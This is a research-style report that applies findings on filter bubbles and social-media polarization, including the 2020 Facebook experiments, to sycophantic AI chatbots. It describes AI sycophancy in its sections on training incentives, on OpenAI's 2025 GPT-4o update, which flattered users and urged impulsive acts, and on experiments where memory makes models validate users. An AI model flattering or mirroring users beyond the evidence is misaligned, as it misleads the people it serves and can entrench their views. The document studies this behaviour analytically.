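# What research on filter bubbles and social media polarization says about the effects of sycophantic AI

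## The fear about feeds and the fear about chatbots that agree

A filter bubble is the one-sided information a person gets when software selects content to suit them. The broader term, echo chamber, covers any setting where a person meets almost only views like their own, whether because of choice, social ties or software. Both terms come from a worry about political polarization that is nearly as old as the public web. For two decades, that worry was mainly about websites, search engines and social media feeds. More recently, many writers have extended it to AI chatbots because they tend to agree with, validate or flatter their users beyond what the evidence warrants, which researchers call sycophancy.

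Researchers have already tested the older fear about feeds. Studies of what people read found smaller echo chambers than the early warnings implied, and large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 barely changed political attitudes. How useful these findings are for predicting the effects of chatbots depends on what the original theory claimed.

### The echo chamber and the filter bubble

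Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, set out the classic version of the worry in *Republic.com* (2001). He borrowed the phrase "Daily Me" from the MIT technologist Nicholas Negroponte, who used it for a news package in which each reader chooses every component in advance. Sunstein argued in *Democracy and the Internet* (2001) that newspapers and television news had worked a little like a public street, where people came across topics and opinions they had not looked for. Readers who fully control what they see lose those encounters. His examples were TiVo recorders and personalized start pages, so in his version people do most of the filtering themselves. Researchers call this selective exposure, the tendency of people to choose material that agrees with them.

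Sunstein relied on group polarization to explain why people become more extreme, since filtering alone would not make them so. Psychologists had found in over a dozen nations that after people discuss a question with one another, they tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. Moderately profeminist women, for instance, become more strongly profeminist after talking with each other. Sunstein gave two explanations and thought the evidence for both was massive. The first is that a group that leans one way will voice many arguments for its side and few against, so even a member who listens fairly and follows the better-argued case will become more extreme. The second is that people want the rest of the group to think well of them, so they adjust toward the dominant position once they learn what it is. The shift is larger when members see themselves as sharing an identity.

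Sunstein hedged these claims more than his reputation suggests. He granted at the outset that the internet was in many ways wonderful for democracy, accepted that social context can shrink or eliminate group polarization, and thought that discussion among like-minded people had probably fueled the antislavery and civil rights movements.

Ten years later, the activist Eli Pariser argued in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that software was now doing the filtering instead of the reader. He started from Google's announcement in December 2009 that it would personalize search for everyone, using 57 signals such as location and past searches. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he asked two friends to search for "BP". One got investment information and the other got news. He had also noticed that his conservative friends had vanished from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked on progressive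 friends' links more often. These are anecdotes, and both friends in the BP story leaned left, so it cannot show software sorting people by politics. They do illustrate the mechanism he had in mind, in which software guesses what a person likes from what they did before, shows them more of it, and refines the guess with the next click. In *How the net traps us all in our own little bubbles* (2011), a newspaper extract from the book, Pariser called the result an endless "you-loop". He argued that, unlike the reader of a partisan magazine, a person in a filter bubble is alone in it, cannot see it from the inside and never chose to enter.

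Both men assumed that selection leaves a person with one-sided material, which then makes the person's views more extreme. To test the exposure part, researchers typically count how much of what people see comes from like-minded sources, whose politics match the user's, and how much comes from cross-cutting sources, whose politics oppose them. These counts don't measure how the material affects people. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, therefore asked whether what people engage with changes what the software shows them, whether what they see changes what they think, and whether what they think changes what they engage with next. They found some evidence for every link in this loop, though the effects tended to be small or to depend on context. They knew of no study of real users that had measured all three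 links consistently enough to show the whole loop operating. They also pointed out that it is hard to say what is wrong with a narrow feed if it doesn't change its reader's opinions, and that many studies of filter bubbles didn't check whether it did.

### Less disagreement or more validation

One-sided information can affect a person by removing disagreement or by adding validation. Much writing on the subject merges the two, but Pariser distinguished them. He wrote that surrounding people with ideas they already hold makes them overconfident, and separately that a filter removes the surprises that make people want to learn.

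His evidence for both premises came from psychology. To show the pull of familiar ideas, he cited a study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same film of a rough football game. The Princeton students counted an average of 9.8 Dartmouth infractions, while the Dartmouth students counted 4.3. To show the effect of surprise, he cited an experiment in which people who read a disorienting story adapted from Kafka then did nearly twice as well at finding patterns in numbers as people who read a tidied-up version. Neither study involved a filter or a feed, so they support his premises but don't test his conclusion about personalization.

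The distinction matters because exposure to disagreement and validation can change independently. If a platform hides posts from the party a woman opposes, she hears less disagreement, but nobody has told her that she is right. A chatbot that praises her argument for rent control gives her validation, while her newspaper and her brother-in-law still disagree with her. A result about hidden posts is therefore weak evidence about praise. A chatbot can also support her and withhold objections in the same answer, by listing five reasons for rent control and none against it, much like the lopsided discussion group in Sunstein's account.

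Experimenters can separate these by choosing which chatbots to compare. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that actively affirms the user's views with a neutral one that presents several perspectives and takes no side. Two of its studies also included a third AI that questions the user and argues back. Without the neutral version, a difference between the other two could come from the affirmation, the challenge, or both.

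### Where sycophancy comes from

Studies have counted different behaviors as sycophancy, including agreement with false statements, endorsement of a user's conduct in a quarrel, support for a user's politics, and failure to question how a user has framed a request for advice. Their cause makes it easier to see what they have in common. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model's responses exploit "quirks in the human evaluators" and look better without being better.

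User approval can influence a language model during training. The model first learns to continue text, and developers then shape how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage for ChatGPT. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of ideal responses, then use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Some signals track whether an answer is correct or safe, and others track whether users like it. If people press thumbs-up slightly more often when a response agrees with them, agreement earns slightly more reward, and over many updates the model drifts toward agreeing. This can happen even if nobody at the company intends it and the model has no aim of pleasing anyone.

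On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. Late on April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

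In its longer account, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' reaction, and it had no test that tracked sycophancy.

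The episode is useful to a forecaster because user approval was the evidence in favor of launch, and that evidence was misleading. It shows almost nothing about how flattery affects people's opinions, because it lasted less than a week and OpenAI's two statements contain no measurement of what users believed before or after. The withdrawn version also doesn't represent an ordinary assistant well, meaning a chatbot that behaves like the consumer products on sale. Many experiments use a chatbot instructed to be more agreeable than an ordinary assistant, a difference that will be important later in this report.

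### The old prediction, moved to chatbots

Writers on sycophantic AI have borrowed the term "echo chamber" from the debate about social media. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* uses it in the title, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) asks whether sycophancy amounts to an echo chamber "on steroids". Part of the argument for the comparison is about commercial incentives. Polarization researchers wrote in the Miami Herald in 2026 that Facebook began ranking posts by popularity in 2009 to hold people's attention, and they considered polarization a by-product. They thought the AI industry was starting to do the same, and were responding to people who hope AI will be the antidote to social media.

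Many chatbots now store details from past conversations, which gives them something like the click history in Pariser's loop. Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, reported that researchers at MIT and Penn State found such features often make a model more agreeable, or more likely to mirror the user's point of view, over long conversations. One of the researchers, Shomik Jain, warned of an echo chamber "that you can't escape". The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) also linked chatbot memory to filter bubbles, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the product "should reflect you" if you ask for a conservative chatbot.

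A feed, however, selects from what other people wrote, while a chatbot, according to *When the Loop Closes* (2026), reflects and elaborates the ideas its user brings. The fear about chatbots is thus mainly about added validation, whereas the theory about feeds began with the loss of disagreement. Because the mechanism differs, the conclusion carried over from feeds, that people will grow more extreme, needs its own evidence for chatbots.

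### What might change in a person

"Polarization" covers several outcomes that can change independently. The most familiar is a person's position on an issue. Attitude extremity is the distance between that position and the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who moves from 70 to 75 becomes more extreme, while someone who moves from 55 to 45 changes sides but stays equally extreme.

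Certainty is separate from extremity, since a person can stay at 70 and grow much surer of that position. In an interview that Harvard Law School published in 2017, Sunstein predicted that people who listen to people like themselves will probably become both more extreme and more confident. Greater certainty may be a sign of entrenchment, which means a view becomes harder to change, whether or not it becomes more extreme. To show entrenchment directly, a researcher would have to present a good counterargument afterwards and see whose views change.

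Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. A voter who rates her own party at 80 degrees and the other at 30 has a gap of 50. That gap can widen even if her views on taxes and immigration don't change.

Research on chatbots also examines how people judge their own conduct, which research on feeds had little reason to study. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reviews one set of experiments that measured how extreme and certain people's views were on political issues such as gun control, and another that asked people in personal conflicts how far they thought they were in the right and whether they would try to repair things. Experiments on personal conflicts, such as a quarrel with a roommate, may be relevant to moral views in general, but they don't measure partisanship.

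These are all facts about individuals. For a society, it also matters whether people who start out leaning opposite ways end up closer together (convergence) or further apart (divergence). If a person at 30 moves to 25 while a person at 70 moves to 75, the gap between them widens from 40 points to 50. If a chatbot shifts both of them five points to the right, it has persuaded two people, but the gap is still 40 points.

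### Reading an effect

Suppose researchers randomly assign half of 2,000 people to use a flattering chatbot for a month and the other half to use an ordinary assistant. At the end, everyone rates from 0 to 100 how strongly they support the side they favored at the start. The group that used the flattering chatbot averages 71, and the other group averages 70.

Whether one point is a lot depends on how much people's answers vary. The standard deviation (SD) measures the typical spread of answers in a group, and researchers use it to compare studies that asked different questions on different scales. If the SD here is 20 points, a one-point effect is 0.05 SD. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 52 percent of it. A shift of 0.2 SD would move the same person ahead of about 58 percent.

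Suppose that only half of the people assigned the flattering chatbot ever opened it. The one-point difference is then an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned a treatment, including on people who received little or none of it. Researchers keep the non-openers in the average because people who open a chatbot may differ from people who don't, and dropping them would undo the benefit of random assignment. If the chatbot had no effect on people who never opened it, its average effect on those who did was two points, or 0.1 SD.

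Chance could also produce a one-point gap. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. Here the interval is about −0.8 to 2.8 points, or −0.04 to 0.14 SD. Because it includes zero, the researchers would report a null result, but that would not show that the flattering chatbot has no effect. The data are consistent with a slight shift toward moderate views, no effect, or a shift of 0.1 SD toward the extreme, but they are hard to reconcile with an average effect of 0.3 SD. For the people who opened the chatbot, every figure doubles, so the upper end becomes about 0.28 SD. With 100 people in each group instead of 1,000, the same one-point gap would have an interval of roughly −4.5 to 6.5 points, and this null result would be almost useless to a forecaster.

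### What a forecast has to name

Nobody can check the claim that sycophantic chatbots polarize people until it names the users, the outcome, the comparison and the time span.

It matters which users are affected, because an average can hide large differences between them. An average effect of 0.05 SD may mean that everyone moved by 0.05 SD, or that one person in twenty moved by a full SD and the rest didn't move. Stray and colleagues suggested that feeds might have small effects on most people and much larger effects on a few. The outcome also has to be one of those above, because a rise in certainty would not confirm a prediction about party hatred.

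Whether a sycophantic AI seems to drive people apart can depend on what it is compared with. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to a measurably sycophantic model made people's choices converge on average, but making the model more sycophantic weakened that convergence. The AI therefore didn't drive people apart overall, though the extra sycophancy pushed in that direction.

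Stray and colleagues also left open the possibility that a single conversation does little but a theme that recurs for years does more. A usable forecast might therefore be that, among adults who discuss politics with an ordinary assistant every week, a year of use will raise attitude extremity by less than 0.1 SD (an illustrative number) compared with a year without it.

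## Measure how much one-sided material people meet

Software can change people's views only through material that reaches them, so a forecaster needs to know how much of that material is one-sided. Researchers can survey people about where they get their news, record which web pages volunteers visit, or obtain a platform's own records of what it showed its users. But people misremember what they read, tracking software misses most of what happens inside apps and all television and print, and a platform's records cover only that platform.

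### What to divide by

Even with perfect records, researchers would have to choose a denominator. Suppose a woman scrolls past 1,000 Facebook posts in a week. Friends, pages and groups that share her politics posted 500 of them, but most of those are about weddings, dogs and football. Only 70 of the 1,000 posts are political, and 50 of those come from her own side. A researcher could correctly report that like-minded sources supply 50 percent of her feed, that like-minded political posts make up 5 percent of it, or that like-minded sources supply 71 percent of the political posts in it. If she also watches the evening news and reads a mainstream paper, the like-minded share of all the political content she sees that week might be under half.

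The 71 percent figure comes closest to measuring what worried Pariser, who thought people would stop meeting the other side. Predicting how far her views will move also requires the 5 percent figure, because it shows how little one-sided material she sees. Much of the apparent conflict in this literature comes from comparing figures with different denominators.

### News diets across the web

Most studies of news habits measure one-sided material as a share of people's news use, and they find that few people hear only one side. *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a literature review from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, defines an echo chamber as a set of media that both magnify one side's messages and insulate them from rebuttal. Researchers can't identify one from a single platform's data, because a person who reads only partisan newspapers may also watch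 the BBC. According to the review, six to eight percent of the British public are in partisan online news echo chambers.

*How Many People Live in Politically Partisan Online News Echo Chambers* (Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) used surveys from seven countries to find people whose news sources all leaned the same way. About 5 percent of internet news users did this. In Britain, the figures were around 2 percent on the left and 5 percent on the right, and the United States was the only country above 10 percent. The researchers judged an outlet's slant by the politics of its audience, so their measure would miss a one-sided article in an outlet with a mixed audience.

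Tracking data give similar or lower numbers. During the 2019 British election, 2 percent of Labour voters and 4 percent of Conservative voters were in like-minded echo chambers online, so the share for the two groups combined was between 2 and 4 percent. An Israeli study of the country's 2013 election found that 3 percent of people were in one.

The numbers are so low partly because most people don't read much news. According to the Reuters Institute, British internet users spend about 3 to 6 percent of their online time with news media, the median person uses one online news source a week, and about a quarter use none. People who rely on one source usually aren't in an echo chamber, because they tend to pick a big broadcaster or another outlet with a politically mixed audience. In all seven countries that Fletcher and colleagues surveyed, many more people used no online news than were in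 an echo chamber.

American browsing records also look less divided than the country's politics. In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, the political scientist Andrew Guess (2021) analyzed records from 2015 and 2016 and found that the news diets of Democrats and Republicans overlapped by nearly 65 percent in 2015 and roughly 50 percent in 2016. A small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites, so slanted reading looks rare when researchers count people but much more common when they count visits.

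Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, studied the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. Reaching articles through social networks and search engines was associated with both greater ideological distance between readers and more exposure to the side each reader liked less. These results are compatible. For example, a reader who only visits a centrist news portal might join Facebook and open four left-leaning articles and one right-leaning article there. Her average reading would move left, away from that of a conservative who did the reverse, but she would also go from reading no right-leaning articles to reading one. Both effects were modest because most news reading came from people going directly to the home page of a favorite, usually mainstream, outlet. The Reuters Institute found the same tendency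 toward slightly more varied news in many other studies of search engines and social media.

### What Facebook showed its users in 2020

Browsing records miss what people scroll past inside an app. For the 2020 election, a group of academics got access to Facebook's records under an agreement that did not let its owner, Meta, restrict or censor the findings. *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) covered every active adult user in the United States. The next section discusses the experiment in the same paper.

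The median Facebook user got 50.4 percent of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from cross-cutting ones between June and September 2020, according to Dartmouth's *Researchers Examine ‘Like-Minded Sources’ on Social Media* (2023). The rest came from sources near the middle. Whether 50.4 percent is a lot depends on what people would see if nothing sorted them. If 40 percent of users leaned left, 40 percent leaned right and 20 percent did neither, and everyone chose friends at random, people on both sides would get about 40 percent of their posts from each camp. Compared with that, the median user saw only slightly more like-minded content but far less cross-cutting content.

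About a fifth of users (20.6 percent) got at least three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and another 30.6 percent got between half and three quarters.

These figures are shares of all the content people saw, including posts that weren't political. One of the researchers told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that political news and information made up less than 7 percent of what people saw. The researchers classified each friend, page or group rather than each post, so a like-minded cousin's holiday photos count as like-minded content. If like-minded sources supplied the same share of political posts as of everything else, their political posts would make up about 3.5 percent of the median user's feed. The true figure is probably higher, because people who post about politics are likely to be more partisan than people who post holiday photos.

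*Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper from the same project, covered only political news and found a sharper divide. It used aggregated data on 208 million American users to compare the political news they could have seen, given their friends, pages and groups, with what the feed showed them and what they engaged with. Ideological segregation was high, and it rose at each step.

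Segregation in this sense is the difference between what conservatives and liberals read. A standard measure, which the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro applied to online news in 2011, starts with the conservative share of each outlet's audience. If the outlets conservatives read have audiences that are 70 percent conservative on average, and the outlets liberals read have audiences that are 30 percent conservative on average, the gap is 40 points. If both groups read the same outlets in the same proportions, the gap is zero. The gap can be large even when both groups read the same outlets, if they read them in different amounts.

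The segregation on Facebook was also lopsided. A substantial part of the political news there had an almost exclusively conservative audience, and no comparable part had an almost exclusively liberal one. Most of the stories that Meta's fact-checking partners had identified as misinformation were in the conservative part. An average for all users would not show this difference, so a forecaster has good reason to ask about the right and left separately.

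### Why the reviews still disagree

Hartmann and colleagues (2025) reviewed 129 studies in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* and found that a study's result depended largely on its method. Studies of who connects with whom, and studies that apply computational methods to social media data, often found echo chambers. Surveys, and studies of what people see across all the media they use, tended not to.

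Some of this difference comes from what the researchers count. A study of retweets records what people chose to pass on, and González-Bailón and colleagues found more segregation in what people engaged with than in what they saw. A study of one platform also leaves out everyone who doesn't use it. In 2021, only 31 percent of people in Britain said they used Twitter, and about half of those used it for news. Surveys may err in the other direction if people remember their habits as more balanced than they are.

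The Reuters Institute gives single-platform studies little weight, and it finds no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. That seems right for estimating how many people see only one side, but it is less helpful for describing what a heavy Facebook user sees in an evening. The evidence suggests that a few percent of people in most of the rich democracies studied, and somewhat over a tenth in the United States, get their online news from one side only. Around a fifth of American Facebook users in 2020 had feeds that leaned heavily toward their own side but were mostly not about politics.

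### How often politics comes up with a chatbot

To measure one-sided exposure from a chatbot, researchers have to find out how often politics comes up in conversations, and then how far the answers lean toward the user's views. They can't count as they would on social media, because there are no friends or pages to label as left or right.

The AI company Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how often politics comes up in conversations with a chatbot. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from a single week. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75 percent of American conversations on the consumer app. About 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting, and in about 0.01 percent the user asked whom or what to vote for. The last figure is rough because it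 represents only about 25 conversations, even if the whole sample was American.

The definition matters even more here than it does for feeds. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a newsletter analysis, used Anthropic data from April and May 2026, sorted by each conversation's main topic. About half a percent of American conversations fell under "politics and public record", which ranked 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. That share is less than a tenth of the October figure for the same product. The elections were nearer in October, but the main reason for the difference is surely the narrower label. A request for help with the grammar of an essay on immigration would probably count as political under the broad definition but not the narrow one. Only 3 percent of the political conversations in the spring data ended in advice or a recommendation,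 while nearly half produced an explanation.

Political conversations with AI also become more common around elections. In states that held primaries in May, their share rose by about 20 percent, according to Free Systems. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10 percent of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the October share. Most people wanted information, but for judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding. Voters usually know little about these contests, so they would have less information to compare a slanted answer with than in a race for governor.

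These numbers don't establish a trend, because the 2024 figure isn't a fair baseline for a single Election Day. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports an election-related share of just over 1 percent, but that is an average over the weeks before that year's vote, and it covers business customers' use of the model as well as the consumer app.

*Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes Anthropic's research tool, in which Claude reads sampled conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each. Anthropic warns that Claude will give an answer even when a conversation offers little to go on. A more serious limit for a forecaster is that each study draws a new random sample of conversations and doesn't follow people over time. If a typical user has 20 conversations a week, a 5.75 percent share for politics could mean that everyone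 touches on politics about once a week, or that one user in seventeen talks about nothing else. The published shares fit both cases, which would call for very different forecasts.

Facebook's "less than 7 percent" and Claude's 5.75 percent are similar mostly by coincidence. A post may take two seconds to scroll past, while a conversation can take half an hour and requires the user to write something. Users of other chatbots may also talk about politics more or less often than Claude's users do.

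### How far the answers follow the user

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, used a chatbot to help him choose candidates in a local school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a candidate forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics more closely approved of his reasoning. Rand still cautioned that AI tends to mirror users' biases and to frame candidates from the voter's own point of view. A chatbot can do that without stating an opinion or complimenting the user.

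Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both this kind of mirroring and ordinary agreement in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, the study behind the MIT and Penn State warning about personalization. They asked 38 American college students to use a chatbot for their usual questions for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and compared their answers with those the same models wrote without any history.

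To measure agreement, they adapted ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Using a test from Cheng and colleagues, they counted how often a model failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Another AI model scored the answers, and it matched the majority of human raters on 81.5 percent of a sample of 300. Without any history, the failure rate ranged from 30 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini.

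The researchers also gave the models a memory profile, a summary of the user drawn from the two weeks of chat, similar to what many consumer chatbots store. The rate rose by about 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or for GPT 5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test. Full chat histories added only 2 to 12 points in the three models affected by profiles, but 25 points in Llama. Random conversations with no information about the user also raised the rate by 5 to 15 points in three models, so some of the increase seems to come from a long context of any kind. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profiles, may matter more than the facts about the user.

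In the political test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained one policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration, abortion and taxes, once with the student's history and once without. The students rated each answer from 1 (very dissimilar to their own political views) to 4 (very similar). On average, the history made no significant difference, but it did make one when the model had accurately inferred the student's politics. If a student rated the model's guess about their views as very accurate, the answers scored a quarter to half a point higher than if the model had declined to guess.

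This is thin evidence for strong political mirroring, and the true effect could be larger or smaller than the one measured. The researchers didn't use memory profiles in the political test, although profiles had the largest effect on advice in most of the models. They also expect mirroring to grow over periods longer than two weeks. On the other hand, all five models date from 2025, and GPT 5.1 showed no increase in agreement even on advice. Without any history, GPT 4.1 Mini already averaged 3.22 out of 4 in a group that ran from very liberal to very conservative. Most students therefore found a generic answer fairly close to their own views, which left little room for the model to become more agreeable.

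### How a chatbot can mirror people and moderate them

A test in the Financial Times seems to point in the opposite direction. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), the journalist John Burn-Murdoch reported that all the widely used chatbots he tested nudge people away from the most extreme positions. According to the news site Hvylya, he took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a US survey, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with simulated users. Half the users gave no hint of their politics, and half had personas drawn from the beliefs of real Americans. Grok nudged users to the right and GPT nudged them to the left, but on average the chatbots steered hardliners away from extreme beliefs, even when they had information about those users' leanings.

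Burn-Murdoch placed this result in a longer history of media. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, he groups chatbots with radio and television, which favored elites and experts, rather than with the printing press and TikTok, which amplify radical and anti-establishment voices. The philosopher Dan Williams has also argued that AI strengthens expert opinion. If they are right, people on both sides who ask the same factual question would tend to get the same answer, which should bring their views closer together. But expert opinion isn't always in the political center. On the causes of climate change, moving people toward expert opinion would change skeptics' views a lot and hardly change anyone else's. Experts also can't settle how to weigh a tenant's security against a landlord's property rights.

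A week later, UnHerd (2026) published a critique calling the analysis "at best, questionable". Simulated users have no opinions to change, so the test is evidence only about exposure, which limits its use for forecasting. The test was also easy to pass in one respect, because someone at the very end of a scale can only be moved toward the middle, and almost any chatbot answer will be milder than that person's own view.

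Burn-Murdoch's finding is nonetheless compatible with that of Jain and colleagues. Place a user's view at *u* on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose the chatbot's answer lies at

*a* = 50 + *k*(*u* − 50),

where *k* measures how closely the answer follows the user. At *k* = 0 everyone gets the same centrist answer. At *k* = 1 the chatbot repeats each user's position back to them, and above 1 it goes further than they do. Now let *k* be 0.4. A user at 90 gets an answer at 66, and a user at 10 gets one at 34. The answers differ by 32 points depending on who asked, so a test like the students' ratings could pick up mirroring. Yet each answer is much closer to the middle than the person who received it, so Burn-Murdoch's test would pick up moderation. Any value of *k* between 0 and 1 produces both, and neither study estimated it.

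If memory raised *k* from 0 to 0.4, chatbots would still pull hardliners inward, but less strongly. That would resemble the experiment described earlier, in which extra sycophancy weakened convergence without reversing it. The formula also assumes a chatbot centered at 50. If the chatbot were centered at 40, it would give a user at 45 an answer at 42, pushing a mild leftist slightly outward while still pulling hardliners inward.

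All of this concerns content, and a chatbot can vary its tone separately. It might first tell the woman from the previous section, who favors rent control, that she has clearly thought hard about this and is right to be angry about what tenants pay. It might then explain that many economists expect rent control to reduce the supply of housing, and describe some alternatives. A conservative landlord asking about the same policy could get an equally warm opening about the burdens of owning property, followed by the same economics. Each would hear a balanced account of the policy and feel that the chatbot was on their side.

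The way chatbots are trained gives some reason to expect this combination. Training on user approval rewards warmth and validation, as OpenAI's account of its 2025 update shows, while developers also work directly on political content. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed in politics and has released an automated test for it. It also said in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that people who ask about political topics should get balanced responses. A chatbot that flattered Democrats and Republicans equally might well pass a test of whether it treats the two sides alike.

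The rent-control conversation would be classed as balanced in a count of one-sided content, even though it contains validation, so the comparison below lists validation separately.

| | Facebook feeds, US adults, 2020 | Chatbots, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | A piece of content shown to a user | A conversation or an answer |
| Share about politics | Less than 7 percent | On Claude, about 5.75 percent by a broad definition before the midterms and 10 percent on Election Day; about 0.5 percent by main topic in the spring |
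| Share on the user's side | Median of 50.4 percent from like-minded and 14.7 percent from cross-cutting sources, counting all content | No comparable figure. Jain and colleagues found more political mirroring only when the model had read the user's politics correctly |
| Position relative to the user | Not measured; political news alone was highly segregated | Milder than hardliners' own views on average, with simulated users (Burn-Murdoch) |
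| Most exposed users | 20.6 percent got at least three quarters of their content from like-minded sources | Unknown, because the shares count conversations and not people |
| Validation of the user | Not part of the count | In personal advice, 30 to 73 percent of answers found no fault with users whom Reddit had judged to be in the wrong, before any memory |
| Main gap | News from everywhere else | Use of other chatbots, and politics combined with memory profiles |

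## Read the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

People with strong views tend to choose friends and pages that share them, so they would have one-sided feeds even if feeds changed nobody's mind. The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, which also produced the Facebook exposure figures above, avoided this problem by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users. Some users saw fewer posts from like-minded sources. Others saw posts in chronological order, saw no reshared posts, or saw no political ads. The researchers also paid a separate group to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks.

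The experiments changed people's feeds a great deal but barely changed how polarized they were. What a forecaster can conclude from this depends on how small an effect each experiment could have detected, and on whether results from a few weeks in late 2020 apply to the years people spend on these platforms.

### Who took part and who was in charge

According to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), Meta set up the project with Natalie Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University amid claims that its platforms had influenced people's political beliefs in 2016. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and they filed their analysis plans before they had the data. They took no pay from Meta, which covered the research costs.

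Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous. But Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that he also thought Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence. That kind of bias would influence which experiments the team ran more than their results.

Meta showed the main invitation to about 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 of them, or 1.3 percent, agreed to take part. The papers on like-minded sources, chronological feeds and reshares report the same figures for Facebook users whose feeds stayed the same, with 53.7 percent of their content coming from like-minded sources and 20.7 percent from cross-cutting ones. So the researchers apparently compared all three treatments with one control group. Anything odd about that group would affect all three results,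 so they are not fully independent evidence.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Nyhan and colleagues randomly assigned 23,377 Facebook users to either their normal feed or one that demoted everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups. The treatment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. It demoted family photos as well as political posts, partly because a post can signal which side someone is on without mentioning an election. The researchers demoted this content as much as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty.

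On a typical day, people in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. People in the treatment group saw 255, of which 92 were like-minded. This cut the like-minded share by about a third, from 53.7 to 36.2 percent. The share from cross-cutting sources rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, and the share from sources near the political middle rose more, from 25.6 to 35.9 percent. Uncivil posts and posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation also became less common. People in the treatment group partly resisted the change. They were more likely than the control group to click on or react to the like-minded posts they did see, and less likely to do so with cross-cutting posts.

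After the election, while the treatment was still running, the researchers measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The two groups differed by 0.03 SD or less on seven of them. On the eighth, how closely people's votes and candidate ratings followed their ideology, the estimated difference was 0.056 SD, with a plausible range of 0.001 to 0.111. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and it pointed toward more partisan choices among people who saw fewer like-minded posts, the reverse of what the echo chamber theory predicts. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction on all eight measures.

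They also looked for effects in subgroups, including people with extreme views, people with little political knowledge and people whose feeds had been especially one-sided. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

### A feed in order of time

The second experiment removed the ranking algorithm. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first for three months. They chose chronological order because it is a simple rule that people understand, and because Facebook had used it before ranking posts by engagement. While they were developing the study, policy advocates also began to propose chronological feeds as a reform.

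People spent much less time on both platforms, and some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent, and the share from cross-cutting sources fell from 20.7 to 18.7 percent, as sources with mixed audiences took up more of the feed. Uncivil content fell by almost half. But people saw more political content, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, from a base of under 3 percent.

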